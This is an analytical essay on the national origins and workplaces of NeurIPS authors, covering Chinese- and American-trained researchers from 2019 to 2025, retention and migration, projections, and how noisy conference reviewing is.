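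In Carnegie China's data, South Korea overtook India between 2022 and 2025. Such a change would be hard to detect in MacroPolo's samples because individual countries contribute so few people. MacroPolo warns that its sample has fewer than 35 authors for the whole Middle East, and the 3% it reported for Iran in 2019 would be about 20 people.

### From shares to numbers

The number of American-trained authors rose even as their share fell. The rise can be estimated from the total number of author places, meaning names on papers, which is the number of papers multiplied by the average number of authors per paper. MacroPolo's 2019 sample had 3.9 authors per paper, so that year's 1,428 papers had about 5,500 places. The Economist's sample has about 6.6, so the 5,823 papers of 2025 had about 38,400. The next table applies the shares from the first series to these totals.

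| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | Growth, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 | 4.1 times |
| Authors per paper | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 1.7 times |
| Author places | 5,500 | 12,500 | 38,400 | 7 times |
| Chinese-trained | 1,600 | 5,900 | 19,600 | 12 times |
| American-trained | 1,100 | 2,200 | 4,600 | 4 times |
| Trained elsewhere | 2,800 | 4,400 | 14,200 | 5 times |

American-trained authors held roughly four times as many places in 2025 as in 2019, but they would have needed seven times as many to keep their 20% share. The estimate doesn't change much with the choice of data. It is 3.8 times with main-track papers alone and 4.6 times with Carnegie China's share for 2025. Sampling error matters more, mostly because the 2019 sample was small, and the true figure could be from about 3.3 to 5.4 times.

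China gained most of its share before 2022, but about three-quarters of the increase in places held by Chinese-trained authors came later. China's share rose only slightly in that later period, but the conference tripled in size.

The average author in 2025 held about 1.5 places on author lists, so there were fewer people than places. If the published shares apply to the 25,677 individual authors in the Carnegie Endowment's count, about 13,000 to 15,000 took their first degrees in China and about 3,100 to 3,400 in the United States.

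In 2019 there were at most 5,500 authors, one for each author place. The number of American-trained authors therefore grew nearly threefold or more, and the number of Chinese-trained authors about eightfold or more. Part of the growth in both groups reflects longer author lists, which fractional counting would remove by giving every paper the same total weight.

### China's supply of graduates

China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in America, according to 凤凰网. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, puts China's total for 2022 at nearly six times America's.

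The ratio can hardly have risen from 3.4 to 6 in two years, so the two sources must define the fields differently. The Council of Economic Advisers warns of this problem. China publishes only broad categories such as "science", and in the American data about a third of the graduates in the matching categories studied subjects with little relevance to AI.

Much of China's lead comes from its population, which is 4.2 times America's. Students' choice of subject also contributes. The Economist reports that about two-fifths of Chinese university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly double the American share.

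China began rapidly expanding university places in 1999. In *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving*, MacroPolo reports that the government made AI a "special discipline" as early as 2012, after which dozens of universities started AI programs and attracted thousands of students. AI talent had once come mainly from a few elite universities such as Tsinghua and Peking, but by 2019 it also came from Nanjing, Wuhan, Dalian University of Technology and others. NeurIPS had about 100 Chinese-trained authors in 2009 and nearly 1,000 a decade later.

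A new student takes years to become an author. Someone who started a four-year degree in 2012 and went straight into a doctorate in 2016 was in the third year of it when submissions for NeurIPS 2019 were due. The graduates of 2022 had reached the same stage by the 2025 deadline. Many authors are older, so the 2025 count mostly reflects decisions that teenagers and universities made in the 2010s or earlier. Students who chose their degree because of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could start in 2023 at the earliest and will mostly graduate in 2027.

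The supply of graduates helps explain why China sends so many authors but, judging by doctorates, it doesn't explain how quickly the number rose. China awarded 65% more science and engineering doctorates than America in 2018 and 99% more in 2022, so the ratio between the countries grew by about a fifth. The ratio of Chinese-trained to American-trained authors at NeurIPS grew by 80% between 2019 and 2022, from 1.45 to 2.6, and was 4.25 by 2025.

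Chinese graduates must therefore have become much more likely to appear on a NeurIPS paper. More of them may have gone into AI, or more of those already in AI may have started writing for this conference. The data on degrees can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would mean China had more AI researchers.

The 2025 ratio, 51% to 12%, is almost exactly the ratio of the two countries' populations. China and America therefore now produce about the same number of NeurIPS authors per head, whereas in 2019 America produced nearly three times as many. That is still a remarkable change in six years, but China looks less exceptional per head than it does in the raw shares.

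Dividing by population also changes the order of the other countries. Carnegie China's group includes about 4 authors per million people for both China and America, about 11 for South Korea and 0.3 for India. These rates depend on who filled in a complete profile, but no plausible correction would bring India close to South Korea.

The choice of degree also affects the comparison. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that America produces 90% more top AI researchers with doctorates than China does, even though China awards twice as many science and engineering doctorates. The council suggests that American graduates may be better equipped for AI research. But about half of America's science and engineering doctorates go to noncitizens, so the estimate also reflects how well American graduate schools recruit abroad. Undergraduate programs rely much less on foreign recruitment, and noncitizens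 received only 11% of America's AI-related bachelor's degrees in 2022.

### The universities behind the first degrees

Tsinghua awarded first degrees to 4% of the NeurIPS authors The Economist counted, and MIT, the leading American university in the count, to 1%. Nine of the ten universities with the most graduates at the conference are in China. *China is winning the AI talent race* doesn't list the ten, so the one outside China could be MIT or a university in a third country.

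In a sample of almost 4,000, 4% is about 160 people and 1% is about 40. Tsinghua's first place is secure. In *America's Got AI Talent*, MacroPolo found that it already led all universities "by a wide margin" in 2019. The bottom of the list is less certain, because probably only a few people separate those universities. With a different random sample of 600 papers, eight of the top ten universities might have been Chinese, or all ten.

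The nine-out-of-ten result follows almost automatically from the national totals, so it adds little separate evidence of China's strength. Tsinghua and MIT each account for about 8% of the authors who took their first degrees in their country. But there are more than four Chinese-trained authors for every American-trained one, so a Chinese university can match MIT's total with only 2% of its country's authors. Several of China's many universities can reach that share.

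Chinese universities outside the top ten trained more than 15% of all authors, which is more than all American universities together. Tsinghua trained 4%, and the other eight Chinese universities in the top ten each trained a smaller share, so the nine together trained less than 36%.

Counting graduates also favors larger universities. Tsinghua has roughly 16,000 undergraduates and MIT about 4,500. The sample includes about 10 authors per thousand current undergraduates for Tsinghua and 9 for MIT. Because MIT's share is rounded to a whole percent, its rate could be anywhere from 4 to 13, so it is unclear which university's rate is higher.

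Ranking universities by authors per student would have its own problems. The California Institute of Technology has only about 1,000 undergraduates, so ten authors in the sample would put it level with Tsinghua, and one research group could supply several of them in a productive year. It is also debatable which students to count, because nearly everyone at MIT studies science or engineering, while a big general university has thousands of students in law, medicine or literature who are very unlikely to write a NeurIPS paper.

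Ranking universities by number of graduates is more useful to a company deciding where to recruit. Ranking them by rate per student is closer to what a school-leaver might want, but it doesn't measure teaching, because Tsinghua and MIT both choose among exceptionally strong applicants, and Tsinghua does so in a country of 1.4 billion people.

### Where the authors are now

Rankings of authors' current institutions look quite different. Here are Carnegie China's top tens, as Herald Economy lists them.

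| Rank | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | Peking University |
| 2 | Tsinghua University | Tsinghua University |
| 3 | MIT | KAIST |
| 4 | Stanford | Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| 5 | Carnegie Mellon | MIT |
| 6 | Microsoft | Stanford |
| 7 | Meta | Google |
| 8 | Peking University | University of Science and Technology of China |
| 9 | University of California, Berkeley | Zhejiang University |
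| 10 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |

In 2022, eight of the top ten universities were American and two were Chinese. By 2025, China had five, America four and South Korea one. KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology university, rose from 15th place to third. Singapore's two main universities moved into the top 20, while ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking.

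The Carnegie Endowment describes KAIST as third "in terms of producing top AI talent", but the ranking goes by where authors study or work now. Stan correctly calls the universities at the top "workplaces". A Tsinghua graduate who is now a doctoral student at Stanford counts for Tsinghua in The Economist's list and for Stanford in this ranking. American institutions do much better in this ranking because their graduate schools and companies bring in people who took first degrees elsewhere.

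Even rankings that use current institutions disagree. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a count for the same 2025 conference by AI World, a data project with ties to a European think tank. That count ranks Tsinghua first, Google second, Peking third and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences fourth. In Carnegie China's ranking, Google is seventh and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences isn't in the top ten.

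AI World counts authorships, so a researcher with five papers seems to count five times in its ranking and once in Carnegie China's. Google would do better in AI World's ranking if its researchers write more papers each or leave more gaps in their profiles. The rules for grouping research units also affect the results for organizations that have several, such as Google or the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

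MacroPolo's older rankings cover all accepted papers and divide the credit for each paper among its authors. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that the number of Chinese institutions in the top 25 of these rankings rose from two in 2019 to six in 2022, while the American number fell from 18 to 15. Zhang reports that Tsinghua and Peking rose from the middle of the list in 2019 to the top five by 2022, but Carnegie China puts Peking eighth that year.

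Chinese universities have risen regardless of the method used, although the exact order depends heavily on it. The rise also extends to the International Conference on Learning Representations, another leading AI conference, which met in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 5,000 of its papers that put Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang and Peking in the top four places.

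## Where Chinese-trained researchers go on to study and work

In 2019, about a third of the Chinese-trained authors at NeurIPS were studying or working in China. That share rose to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025, according to The Economist. Carnegie China's figures for those two years are 57% and 69%. The Economist's increase since 2022 is only slightly larger than its margin of error, but Carnegie China found a similar increase among several times as many people, so the rise is probably not due to chance.

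Some other countries keep a larger share of their graduates than China does. The Carnegie Endowment reports that 89% of American-trained authors were in the United States in 2025, and 77% of South Korean-trained authors were in South Korea. China now keeps a larger share than Europe, which kept 60%.

### Staying on and coming back

The retention share rose both because fewer people left and because more of those who left came back. The Economist found that 12% of Chinese-trained authors with a graduate degree from abroad were back in China in 2019, and 28% in 2025. It also writes that by 2025 three-fifths of "AI researchers" continued their studies in China. That almost certainly refers only to Chinese-trained researchers, since just 51% of all authors took their first degree there.

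These figures allow a rough estimate of which change mattered more. If 95% of those who stayed in China for graduate school are still in the country, they would make up 57% of Chinese-trained authors in 2025 (95% of 60%). Returnees would add 11% (28% of the remaining 40%), which gives the reported total of 68%. For 2019, the same calculation with a return rate of 12% implies that only about a quarter had stayed for graduate school.

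On these assumptions, graduate study at home accounts for two-thirds to four-fifths of the rise in retention, depending on which change comes first in the calculation. The higher return rate accounts for the rest. Even that share may be too high, because the calculation applies the 28% to people still studying abroad, who haven't had a chance to go back.

### The shift in workplaces

As retention rose, China overtook the United States as the country where the most NeurIPS authors work. The table combines figures from MacroPolo, as Sheehan and Zhuang cite them, with figures from The Economist and Carnegie China. The decimals come from The Information.

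| Authors working in | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, MacroPolo | 2025, The Economist | 2022, Carnegie China | 2025, Carnegie China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11% | 28% | 37% | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 59% | 42% | 32% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Elsewhere | 30% | 30% | 31% | 26.5% | 25.2% |

The share working in all other countries hardly changed in either series, so China gained almost exactly what America lost.

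China's five-point lead over the United States in The Economist's sample is uncertain on its own. The lead has a margin of error of about 4.4 points if co-authors' workplaces are as strongly correlated as the earlier estimate assumed for their first degrees (ρ = 0.4). The real margin is probably wider, because co-authors often share an employer. But China also leads in Carnegie China's larger group and in Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a compilation of conference data that lists 12,046 affiliations in China and 9,058 in the United States.

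The studies seem to disagree about how much American institutions rely on Chinese-trained researchers. In 2019, 27% of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree and 31% had an American one. The essay *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"* quotes MacroPolo's figures for 2022 as 38% and 37% respectively. The Economist's figures for 2025 are roughly 35% for each. These figures suggest that the Chinese-trained share has fallen by about three points since 2022, whereas Carnegie China found a four-point rise over the same period.

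Sampling error alone could explain the conflict. MacroPolo's 38% is based on only about 360 people, and the change from 38% to 35% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 6. That range includes Carnegie China's result. Carnegie China compared larger groups, so its finding deserves more weight. The Chinese-trained share at American institutions most likely stayed level or rose a little.

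This share held up even though more Chinese-trained researchers stayed in China. To show how both are possible, the next table gives each group as a percentage of all NeurIPS authors, calculated from the MacroPolo and Economist figures.

| Chinese-trained authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In China | 11% | 27% | 35% |
| At American institutions | 16% | 16% | 11% |
| Elsewhere | 2% | 4% | 5% |
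| Total | 29% | 47% | 51% |

Between 2019 and 2022, nearly all the growth in the Chinese-trained share came from researchers in China, while Chinese-trained researchers at American institutions stayed at 16% of all authors at the conference. That figure fell to 11% by 2025. But the total share of authors at American institutions also fell by a quarter over the same period, so Chinese-trained researchers still made up about the same proportion of authors at those institutions.

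Applying these percentages to the earlier estimate of author places (names on papers) gives about 900 places for Chinese-trained authors at American institutions in 2019, 2,000 in 2022 and 4,300 in 2025. The NeurIPS figures are therefore evidence that America attracts a smaller share of China's AI researchers, but they don't show that it has fewer of them.

### Net flows and the 30-to-1 ratio

For 2025, the Carnegie Endowment gives America a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. A reconstruction from the published percentages shows that each figure is the difference between how many authors work in a country and how many took their first degree there, not migration in a single year. Carnegie China's group has 10,280 people.

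| | Work there | First degree there | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.2%, or 3,516 | 13.3%, or 1,367 | +2,149 |
| China | 40.6%, or 4,174 | 57.4%, or 5,901 | −1,727 |

Both results are within four people of the published figures, and the differences are due to rounding. A professor who moved from Beijing to California in 1995 and a student who arrived in 2024 count equally toward the 2,145.

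The totals also depend on the size of the group. Carnegie China's data for 2022 seem to cover about 3,150 people, and the same calculation gives a net gain of roughly 840 for America and a net loss of 600 for China. America's net gain was much larger in 2025, at 2,145, but it fell from 26.6% to 20.9% as a share of the group. China's net loss shrank from 19.2% to 16.8% of the group.

Carnegie China's most quoted result is that the flow of talent between China and the United States runs 30 to 1 in America's favor, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) explains that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, one had made the reverse move. This ratio also compares Chinese-trained authors now in America with American-trained authors now in China, regardless of when they moved.

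Very few American-trained authors must work in China. If Chinese-trained researchers were 42% of the American workforce in 2025, four percentage points above MacroPolo's figure for 2022, there were about 1,480 of them. With 30 Chinese-trained researchers in America for every American-trained author in China, there would be about 49 in the latter group. Some of those are probably Chinese citizens who went to America at 18 and later returned.

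For 2022, the same method gives only about 12 people. A few more or fewer would have changed the ratio a lot, so the drop from 46 to 30 could easily be chance.

Much of the imbalance reflects the size of the two groups, because Carnegie China counts 4.3 Chinese-trained authors for every American-trained one. About 25% of the Chinese-trained authors were in America, and about 3.6% of the American-trained authors were in China. A Chinese-trained author was therefore about seven times as likely to be in the other country, a large difference but much smaller than 30 to 1.

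### The 100 researchers who were in America in 2019

All these percentages compare different people in different years. Sheehan and Zhuang instead tracked the 100 Chinese-trained authors at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese companies or universities and three were in other countries.

Of the 87 researchers, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. More than half of those at companies worked for one of seven technology giants, including Google and Nvidia. The ten who went to China included two startup founders, two leaders at large technology companies, and five professors at top universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi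 models.

Losing 13 of 100 people in six years works out to about 2.3% a year. With a sample that size, the 87% retention rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, but it agrees with older evidence. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that through 2018, nine out of ten Chinese nationals with American doctorates in AI stayed in the United States for at least five years.

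The follow-up and the 28% return rate for 2025 can differ because they describe different groups. The 100 were all still in America in 2019, so the sample leaves out anyone who had gone home straight after a degree. The return rate includes those people and people who studied outside America, but only if they had a NeurIPS paper that year. Researchers who stay in America and join companies that publish little drop out of the count, which raises the return rate.

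Younger people may also be more willing to leave. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 30% of the AI researchers around them return to China. This is one person's impression, but it describes people who are choosing a first job, whereas most of the 100 had already chosen theirs by 2025.

Most Chinese-trained researchers already in America could stay even if new arrivals fell sharply. At the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, a group of 1,000 would lose 23 people a year. If annual arrivals fell by 80%, from 150 to 30, the group would still grow.

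Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers and developers of all nationalities moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country by the report's measure. Fortune (2026) adds that more of these researchers and developers are still entering the country than leaving.

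These percentages imply that for every 100 people who moved in 2017, about 55 moved the year before last and 11 last year. About half of the fall since 2017 therefore happened last year. Delays in recording recent moves may explain some of that drop, and the next edition will help check this.

A prolonged fall in arrivals would eventually reduce the number of experienced researchers too, because today's doctoral students will be the professors and senior engineers of the 2030s. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute suggests in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) that the fall in arrivals may ultimately matter more than the departures. The effect should appear early in counts of NeurIPS authors, because so many of them are students.

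### Two to one by 2028?

The Economist projects that by 2028 top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in America by two to one, if "the trend of the past decade continues". It doesn't show the calculation. The most obvious method is to assume that the changes between 2022 and 2025 repeat. China's share rose 9 points in that period and America's fell 10, so by 2028 they would be 46% and 22%, a ratio of 2.1 to 1.

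Other ways of extending the trend are just as reasonable. The ratio of Chinese-based to American-based authors rose from 0.67 in 2022 to 1.16 in 2025. If it rose by the same amount over the next three years, it would reach about 1.65, while the same percentage increase would take it to 2.

| What continues after 2025 | MacroPolo and The Economist | Carnegie China |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each country's share | 2.1 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
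| Step in the ratio | 1.65 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Percentage growth in the ratio | 2.0 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

The two-to-one projection is near the middle of these results, so The Economist didn't pick an extreme method. But all of them extrapolate from the change between two years, so any sampling error in that change carries over into the projection. If China had really gained only 5 points and America had lost only 6, the first method would give 1.6 to 1 with The Economist's data. A straight-line trend also can't continue for long, and this one would leave America with no NeurIPS authors by about 2035.

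China would need about 46% of all authors for the ratio to reach two to one, if other countries keep their 31%. That would happen if the Chinese-trained share rose from 51% to 55% and retention rose from 68% to 79%. Both increases would match the pace since 2022 and are plausible, but each gets harder to sustain as the percentages rise, and growth in the Chinese-trained share has already slowed.

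The only newer evidence is from another conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, held in April 2026. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) reports that Chinese institutions made up about 40% of author affiliations on its poster papers, and American ones about 30%. That ratio of 1.33 to 1 matches Paper Copilot's list for NeurIPS 2025, but the data come from only a few months later and from a different mix of researchers. NeurIPS 2026 will be a better test. If the ratio is on a path to 2 to 1, The Economist's method should give about 1.4 to 1 there.

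### Why more of them are in China

Explanations of the shift usually cite both American policies that push researchers away and Chinese opportunities that draw them home. Events after May 2025, when NeurIPS 2025 closed its author lists, can't have influenced the count. Any main cause must also explain why most of the rise in retention came before 2022.

Retention may have risen partly because more of the graduates who stay in China now publish at NeurIPS. The great majority of China's graduates have always stayed in the country, but few of them wrote NeurIPS papers in 2019, before Chinese universities had a large presence at the conference. By the earlier estimate, the places held by Chinese-trained authors in China grew from about 600 in 2019 to 13,300 in 2025, while those held by Chinese-trained authors elsewhere grew from about 1,000 to 6,300. This change could raise retention a good deal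 even if nobody changed their plans, but the NeurIPS data can't show how much.

**American visa rules.** In May 2020, President Trump ordered a suspension of entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers, which the Carnegie Endowment names as a likely cause. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) describes the controls as aimed at students from universities linked to China's policy of combining military and civilian technology. Damien Ma, who led the Carnegie China study, now wants Washington to rescind the order, according to 凤凰网.

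The order came too late to explain most of the early rise. A doctoral student in the third year of a degree at the NeurIPS 2022 deadline had started in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang report that from 2018 onward, Chinese students faced long visa delays and proposals to ban them, followed by pandemic travel bans, so some had reasons to stay home before the order. The order could have had a larger effect on NeurIPS 2025 authors, many of whom chose a graduate school after 2020. However, Carnegie China found that the share of Indian researchers working in America also fell, and the order doesn't apply to them, so something broader must have contributed.

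The fee for new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners, can't have affected the 2025 count. Stan reports that the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee in September 2025 and has since proposed raising it to $103,265.

CNN reports that the Trump administration's push for massive cuts to federal research budgets is one of the changes helping Chinese universities to recruit. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, told CNN that these universities see American policy as "a gift from Trump". The cuts may well affect later conferences, but Trump's second term began less than four months before the NeurIPS 2025 author lists closed, so few people could have lost funding, moved to China and joined a paper in that time.

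The Justice Department's China Initiative, launched in 2018, led to investigations of many academics of Chinese descent, and several prominent cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them. More recently, according to The Economist, Purdue University withdrew offers to over 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China.

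Returns increased in these years. Times Higher Education cites a Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars in which the number of ethnic Chinese scientists moving from overseas to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. That study covers many fields, and the rise began long before 2018. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up is evidence against a large effect on established AI researchers, because 87 of the 100 stayed through the worst of this period.

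Suspicion can also make people change employers without leaving the country. The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Yao Shunyu left the AI company Anthropic partly because its executives had called China a serious security threat, and then joined Google. Suspicion may have a stronger effect on students who haven't yet come to America, but these data can't measure it.

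The Qiming Plan, a Chinese government program for attracting researchers from abroad, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), generous research grants and help with housing. Such schemes may have helped to raise the return rate from 12% to 28%, though some returnees would have come without a government offer. On the estimate above, returns explain at most about a third of the rise in retention, and recruitment from abroad can't explain why so many people never left.

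**Jobs and graduate programs in China** are the best-supported explanation, because they can explain why people stay as well as why they return. Sheehan told KrASIA that people had to come to the United States to do the best AI research five or ten years ago, but that China had many such jobs by 2025. Chinese companies including Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had recruiting booths at NeurIPS that year. The early-career returnees whom The Economist interviewed complained of long hours and fierce competition, but said that the job market, interesting work and being near their families mattered more.

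Accounts differ on how well the jobs pay. Ma calls compensation at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, while Times Higher Education reports that Silicon Valley packages are often two or three times those at China's big technology firms. Both could be right if a few AI companies pay far more than the rest of the industry. Some Chinese AI and chip companies also give engineers shares to encourage them to stay, according to Stan.

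The growth of graduate study in China accounts for most of the rise in retention. Jobs at the newest AI companies can't have caused the early rise, since DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023, and graduate programs fit the timing better. Brookings also argues that better AI education in China is persuading top students to stay. A student who can work with a strong research group in Beijing or Shanghai has less reason to spend five years abroad.

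China has also begun to make leaving harder. *China is keeping its best AI talent to itself via travel restrictions* (2026) reports that by March 2025 officials were advising leading AI founders and researchers to avoid trips to America. Authorities later barred the two founders of Manus, an AI startup that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving the country. Since September 15, 2026, new exit rules have also applied to people who violate export controls. These measures target few people and mostly came after the 2025 count. If they spread, a higher retention share would no longer indicate that researchers prefer to stay.

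### Few researchers come from elsewhere

China has attracted few researchers who trained in other countries, so its rise as a workplace comes almost entirely from its own graduates. Of the 5,901 people in Carnegie China's group who took their first degree in China, about 4,070 (69%) stayed. The group has 4,174 people working in China, which leaves about 100 who trained elsewhere, or 2% to 3%. The same calculation for the United States gives about 2,300 people, or 65% of those working there.

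The government is trying to change this. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a new visa for scientists and lucrative research grants offered over the past two years. Newsday reports that the K visa, for young science and technology graduates, doesn't require a job offer. The visa set off an angry reaction online in China, where many new graduates were struggling to find work, according to The New York Times' *China Wants Foreign Scientists. The Public Says No, Thanks* (2025).

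IANS presents the Carnegie China results as a sign that these incentives have had limited success. The grants may have had time to work, but the K visa took effect in October 2025, almost five months after NeurIPS closed its author lists. The figures show how few foreign-trained researchers China had before the visa, so they can't be used to judge whether it works.

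## What an accepted paper and a place in its author list show

MacroPolo treats NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, and the Carnegie Endowment calls them the "Navy Seals" of the field. Getting a paper into NeurIPS is hard, but reviewers select papers rather than people, and a paper's six or seven authors can have done very different amounts of work.

### A quarter of submissions, not of researchers

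NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its 2025 submissions. The accepted authors would be the top quarter of researchers only if everyone in the field had submitted exactly one paper and reviewers had ranked the papers perfectly. But many researchers submitted nothing, and others submitted several papers. At the average rate, someone with one submission had a 25% chance of getting in, and someone with five had a 76% chance of getting in at least once, if the decisions were independent. Well over a quarter of the people who submitted probably ended up in the program.

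Authors can also revise a rejected paper and send it to the next conference, so one conference's acceptance rate understates how many papers eventually get into a leading conference. Three tries at 25% each would give a 58% chance of acceptance, though real chances vary because a weak paper may stay weak.

NeurIPS accepted 1,428 of 6,614 submissions in 2019, or 21.6%, according to MacroPolo. At that rate it would have accepted about 4,660 papers in 2025 instead of 5,290, so the higher acceptance rate accounts for only about 630 of the 3,862 additional papers, and growth in submissions accounts for the rest. To keep the 2025 program at its 2019 size, the chairs would have had to reject more than 93% of submissions.

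Whether the authors are still "elite" depends on what the word means. NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors, so they can't all be among the world's best five thousand researchers. They could still be the top fraction of a much larger field, but only if the additional submissions were about as good as the earlier ones.

Scores from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) give some reason for doubt. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) examined the public ratings that reviewers gave before any discussion. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of reviewed papers grew 2.4 times, but the number with an average rating of at least 6 (marginally above the acceptance threshold) grew by only half.

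Reviewers may simply have become more reluctant to give high marks. However, the share of low marks hardly changed, which is some evidence that reviewers did not become harsher in general. If NeurIPS has changed in the same way, more of its accepted papers are now close to the cutoff. The chairs of the 2025 conference were nevertheless "optimistic that on balance" their decisions matched the standards of earlier years.

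### How repeatable the decisions are

NeurIPS has twice tested its decisions by having two committees review the same papers. In 2014, the program chairs chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions for the experiment. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, but assigned the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. The committees worked independently, and the authors had to write a separate reply to each. A paper got into the conference if either committee accepted it.

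Four of the papers dropped out before review. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) reports that the committees both accepted 22 of the other 166, both rejected 101 and disagreed on 43.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 repeat of the experiment, which used about 10% of that year's submissions. The conference was about five times larger by then. The table compares the two experiments. Its 2021 acceptances come from *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026).

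| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Rejected by both | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 39% | 35% |
| Chance that the other committee agreed with an acceptance | 51% | 49% |

The 23% disagreement rate is fairly low partly because committees reject most papers and often agree on rejections by chance alone. The last row is more informative for a count of authors with accepted papers, because it shows that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if NeurIPS had run its reviewing again with new people. In both years, agreement was about a third of the way from random to perfect.

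The 2021 experiment is the most recent of its kind at NeurIPS, but the NeurIPS chairs' account of 2025 gives several reasons to expect noisy decisions. They needed 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, and more of the area chairs were new to the job than before. Some topics had grown so quickly that even experienced reviewers struggled with them. The NeurIPS chairs also relied less on reviewers' bids for papers, because of concerns about fake accounts and groups of researchers who favor each other's work. Relying more on automatic matching probably added a different kind of error.

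The chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised a score just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion with the area chair. In the Datasets and Benchmarks track, scores could be so close that NeurIPS asked senior area chairs to rank the papers in their batches and explain their choices.

Two studies from 2026 use ICLR's public scores to estimate what a second committee would have decided. Huang puts disagreement at 20% to 25% for 2017–2025 and finds no robust trend. The method probably underestimates disagreement slightly. When tested on the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9% disagreement among papers that reached a decision, compared with an actual 26.6%.

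Arbuzov and colleagues find that first-round ratings have become less informative. In their model, a second round of reviewing would have accepted 56% of the same papers in 2023. For the 2027 conference, whose reviews came out this autumn, the figure is 47%. Random selection would match 32%. In the model, a paper in the top tenth has a one-in-four chance of rejection in 2027, up from one in eight. Most of the decline in the last year comes from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper.

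The studies differ on the trend partly because Huang uses scores from after the discussion. Arbuzov and colleagues find no trend in those scores either, but they show that discussion can make reviewers agree more without improving the selection of papers. When they simulated the score changes without adding new information, agreement rose and the selection got worse. Real discussions can add information, so the simulation doesn't prove that they make the selection worse.

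Neither study can measure how good the papers are. Arbuzov and colleagues define "quality" in their model as whatever independent reviewers of a paper would agree on, and reviewers can all make the same mistake.

### What luck does to a country's share

This much luck matters a great deal to a doctoral student with one submission but much less to a national total, because thousands of lucky and unlucky decisions largely cancel out. Even if NeurIPS had picked its 5,290 papers from the 21,575 submissions by lottery, a country with half of the submissions would have had a 95% chance of getting between about 48.8% and 51.2% of the accepted papers.

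Luck in reviewing moves each country's share of accepted papers toward its share of submissions. Suppose Chinese teams wrote 60% of the submissions, but perfect reviewing would give them 50% of the places. If a lottery decided half of the places, they would get 55%. If their papers were better than average, the same lottery would lower their share. Random error doesn't inherently favor any country, but it helps those that submit many below-average papers. The Economist and MacroPolo counted only accepted papers, so their data can't show whether luck raised or lowered China's share.

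Consistent bias is more serious because it doesn't cancel out. Although reviewing is double-blind, MacroPolo notes that senior area chairs and program chairs can see the authors' names. Huang cites a study of ICLR from 2017 to 2020 that reported institutional bias. If decision-makers prefer famous universities, countries with more of them gain places. Reviewers might also mark down awkward English, even when they don't know who wrote it. Neither NeurIPS experiment could detect such a bias if both committees shared it.

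### Acceptances or citations

MacroPolo objects to citation counts for reasons besides survey articles and groups that cite one another. A paper on a very narrow topic can collect citations because there is nothing else to cite, and MacroPolo also argues that cultural biases affect whose work other researchers see. It says that acceptance at a selective conference "strikes a good balance" between the quantity and quality of research.

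Another advantage of counting accepted papers is speed. The Economist published its count three months after NeurIPS 2025, before the papers had much time to attract citations. By the time there were enough citations to judge that year's research, many of its student authors would have changed jobs.

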